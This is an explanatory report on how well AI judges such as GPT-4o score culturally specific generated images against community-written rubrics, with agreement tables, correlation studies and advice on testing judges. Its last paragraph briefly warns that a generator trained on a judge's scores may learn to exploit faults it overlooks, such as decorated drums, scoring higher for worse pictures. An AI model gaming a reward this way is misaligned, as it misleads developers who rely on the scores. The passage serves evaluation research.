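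GPT-4o would still be useful as a filter. The human annotator accepted 12% of the saree pictures, but about half of those that GPT-4o passed. For canes the acceptance rate rises from 40% to about 76%, and for notetakers from 8% to about 25%. A designer who needs one good picture would have far fewer to look through.

Using the judge to decide what to fix would be misleading. It passed 17% of the snake boats and 12% of the board games, which suggests that the board games need more work. The human annotator passed none of the boats and 18% of the board games, which suggests that the boats do.

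### Faults the judge misses

Agreement on single criteria varied even more. GPT-4o's answers matched the annotator's on 98% of pictures for whether a cane had white sections, but on only 39% for whether braille was valid. But all fifty canes had some white, so a judge that always answered yes would have matched the annotator every time on color. To tell whether a judge can apply a criterion, evaluators need to know how often it accepts pictures that meet the criterion and how often it rejects pictures that don't.

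| Criterion | Agreement | Accepted when met | Caught when broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cane has white sections | 98% | 98% | No cane broke it |
| Saree shows pleats and drape | 89% | 87% | 90% |
| Drum lies on its side | 88% | 89% | 88% |
| Cane has no candy-cane stripes | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| Cane handle is not curved | 87% | 97% | 72% |
| Game board's pits are round and evenly spaced | 83% | 96% | 0% |
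| Drum has black discs | 53% | 100% | 41% |
| Braille is valid | 39% | 76% | 35% |
| Drum has straps along the body | 39% | 93% | 14% |

Agreement exceeded 80% for 44% of the criteria. But there were only six of the 48 on which GPT-4o both accepted at least 80% of the pictures that met the criterion and rejected at least 80% of those that broke it. The result for one of the six depends on a single faulty picture. GPT-4o's usual mistake was to accept a picture that broke the criterion.

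GPT-4o could also reach the right verdict without identifying the main fault. The annotator found that 80% of the drums lacked proper discs. GPT-4o rejected 79% of the drums but flagged the discs in only 33%. A developer who relied on its answers would have rejected roughly the right number of drums and then tried to fix the wrong features.

The missed faults matter more as generators improve. When GPT-Image-1, the best of the five generators, got a drum or a notetaker wrong, the main faults were decoration on the drum and invalid braille on the notetaker. As the judge, GPT-4o detected only 18% of the decorated drums and 35% of the invalid braille. A judge that is good at detecting obvious errors, such as a plate of food in place of a boat, will therefore perform worse when the remaining errors are small.

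### How well automatic scores match people's ratings

*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings for pictures of social life rather than objects. Four generators produced 3,637 pictures from prompts about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and holidays in ten countries. Three people from the relevant country rated each picture, considering both what the prompt said and what it implied. For example, a prompt about a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding doesn't mention a sacred fire, but a viewer who knows such weddings will expect one.

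The researchers measured the rank correlation between the automatic scores and people's ratings. For how well a picture matched its prompt, UnifiedReward, an open model trained on human judgments of AI output, had the highest correlation of the automatic measures at 0.31. VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o, reached 0.30. The correlation between human raters was only 0.38. Software is therefore not far behind a single rater at predicting another rater's score, but neither predicts it very well.

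VIEScore's explanations for its scores matched the raters' complaints less well, averaging 2.19 out of 5 when other AI models compared the two. Giving VIEScore the raters' guidelines raised this to 2.37 and its correlation from 0.30 to 0.32. Training seems to help more than instructions. UnifiedReward, whose training wasn't specifically about culture, reached a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built from.

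Another approach asks less of the model. Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025), in *Culture in Action*, had language models list what a picture of an activity in a given country should contain, such as clothing, objects and the arrangement of people. A vision model then described each generated picture without scoring it, and software compared the description with the list. The final score is

faithfulness = (A + (1 − H) + (1 − E)) / 3,

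where A is the share of expected details that appear, H is the share of details in the picture that match nothing on the list, and E measures stereotyped details that are stronger than in real photographs. The result correlated 27% better with human judgments than asking a model for a score directly.

The penalty for exaggeration matters because older measures can give exaggerated pictures higher scores. When Malakouti and colleagues asked for pictures of "elephant ant man", an Indonesian version of rock-paper-scissors, CLIPScore gave the higher score to a picture with elephants in it.

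However, language models also wrote the lists of expected details. If a list for the mridangam left out the black disc, an image that correctly showed the disc would gain no points for it and might lose points for including an unexpected detail. A list written by players and makers would avoid this. Combining such lists with plain description seems more promising than using either method alone.

### Newer judges

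GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably detect small details better. The evidence for this is indirect, though, because none of the newer tests uses the six rubrics.

The most relevant test is in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, where five models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, scored the same illustrated stories as representatives of five African communities. They used the same general scale from 0 to 100, without examples from the communities. The correlations were:

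| Community | Lowest of the five judges | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Hausa | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Kikuyu | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Xichangana | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.26 | 0.40 |

A developer who tested a judge only on the Luo stories would have concluded it was excellent. Results differ much more between communities than between models, so switching to a better model may help less than checking the judge in each community. The Xichangana correlations are low partly because the representatives gave nearly all the stories similar marks, which leaves little to rank.

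A judge can also rank stories well and still score them too high or too low. The models gave the Xichangana stories between 60 and 69 points on average, while the representatives gave them 24.5. With a pass mark of 50, a typical story would have passed even though the community thought it was bad. But GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 scored the Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low.

Machine judges have been lenient in other studies too. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash gave written answers higher marks than a human did on every measure. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) found that newer models rated AI-generated pictures more generously than people did, and hand-drawn sketches more harshly. If polish raises a model's ratings, it may also raise the rating of a picture that shows the wrong drum.

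Models may also be improving slowly as judges in general. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), models rated pairs of written critiques of photographs. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.53, GPT-5.5's at 0.57 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 0.58. Rating critiques is very different from counting braille dots, so these results don't rule out a bigger improvement in counting.

A model that can't identify an object may still be able to check a description of it against a reliable record. *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision models, including the small models GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 750 museum objects. The models had to name each object's title, culture, period, origin and maker, and they got all five right for only 2% to 8% of objects. A language model graded these answers against the museums' catalogues, and it agreed with human verdicts (a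 kappa of 0.79) about as closely as two human graders agreed with each other (0.77). The researchers chose this grader after testing four candidates on more than 3,000 human decisions.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

People who hold the interpretive view would object that some of what community members know can't go into a checklist. Agarwal and colleagues accept that people may grasp a concept only intuitively, and some workshop participants in South Asia could say only that a picture had a "vibe".

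Disagreement between the two annotators provides some evidence for this objection. The saree rubric rules out "heavy embellishments", and they agreed on this criterion for only 58% of the pictures. The annotator who had led the workshop remembered that participants didn't mind decoration woven into the gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. The written rule left out this distinction, and the other annotator took it to forbid any decoration.

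But one more sentence in the rubric would have fixed this, so the knowledge could have been written down. Other disagreements were even simpler. One annotator thought that a cane with white "sections" needed at least two of them, while the rubric's author had meant any white part. For matters of degree, such as how narrow a snake boat must be, a few example pictures that pass and a few that fail would probably work better than more words.

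People also may not be aware of a rule until they see a picture that breaks it. A Xichangana participant in Mozambique pointed out that nobody wears a hat to a medical consultation, because it is disrespectful. Few people would think to list this rule in advance, but it is easy to add afterwards, and a machine could check it. A rubric should therefore grow as new mistakes appear.

The objection is stronger when each detail is acceptable but the whole is not. In the African study, a Kikuyu name in an otherwise foreign story felt "thrown in", yet it would have earned credit on a checklist that included local names. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) describes judges instructed not to reward cultural symbols merely for their number, but following that instruction still depends on the model's judgment of which symbols belong. Adding detail to the checklist would not settle whether a street in Lahore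 should have electricity poles, since that depends on what the picture is for.

### Which criteria to give to a machine

The results for GPT-4o support using a machine to check a few visible, well-defined features, such as whether the drum lies on its side or whether the saree's drape is visible. Valid braille, drum straps and black discs are equally visible, so a newer model might be able to check them too, but it would need to be tested on each one.

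Some criteria, as written, shouldn't be given to a machine or a person to judge. The rubrics require a drum to have a jackwood body and heads of goat, cow or buffalo skin, and a game board to be made of teak. A photograph rarely shows which species the wood or skin came from. Community members could replace these criteria with the color and grain they expect to see, or drop them.

Criteria about degree, such as heavy embellishment, need example pictures and regular checks by people. People rather than a machine should judge whether a picture demeans someone or suits its purpose.

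A test of a judge needs enough pictures of both kinds for each criterion. Only three of the fifty canes lacked a tip, which is too few to show whether a judge would notice. If a judge really misses 10% of faults, the chance that it catches all of 29 faulty pictures is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05.

A judge that catches 29 out of 29 faults probably misses fewer than one in ten. Where generators rarely make a mistake, the developer can create examples by editing good pictures, such as by removing the tip of the cane. The judge also has to accept a similar number of correct pictures, or it could pass the test by rejecting everything. At least two people who know the object should label the pictures separately, and the judge should agree with them about as well as they agree with each other.

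A developer who knows a judge's error rates can also correct its totals. If it passes a share g of the good pictures and a share b of the bad ones, then

true share of good pictures = (share passed − b) / (g − b).

For the saree, g was 0.87 and b was 0.12. If the judge passed half of a new generator's sarees, the estimated share of correct sarees would be (0.50 − 0.12) / 0.75, or about 51%. But if the new generator made subtler mistakes and b rose to 0.30, the estimate would be about 35%. The developer therefore has to repeat the human check on a small sample whenever the generator or the judge changes.

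The sample also has to include pictures the generator made after being trained or selected using the judge's scores. Wallach and colleagues list "consequential validity", or evidence about what happens when people use a measuring tool, among the kinds of evidence such a tool needs. If a developer rewards a generator for passing a judge that overlooks decorated drums, the generator may learn to draw more of them and get higher scores for worse pictures.
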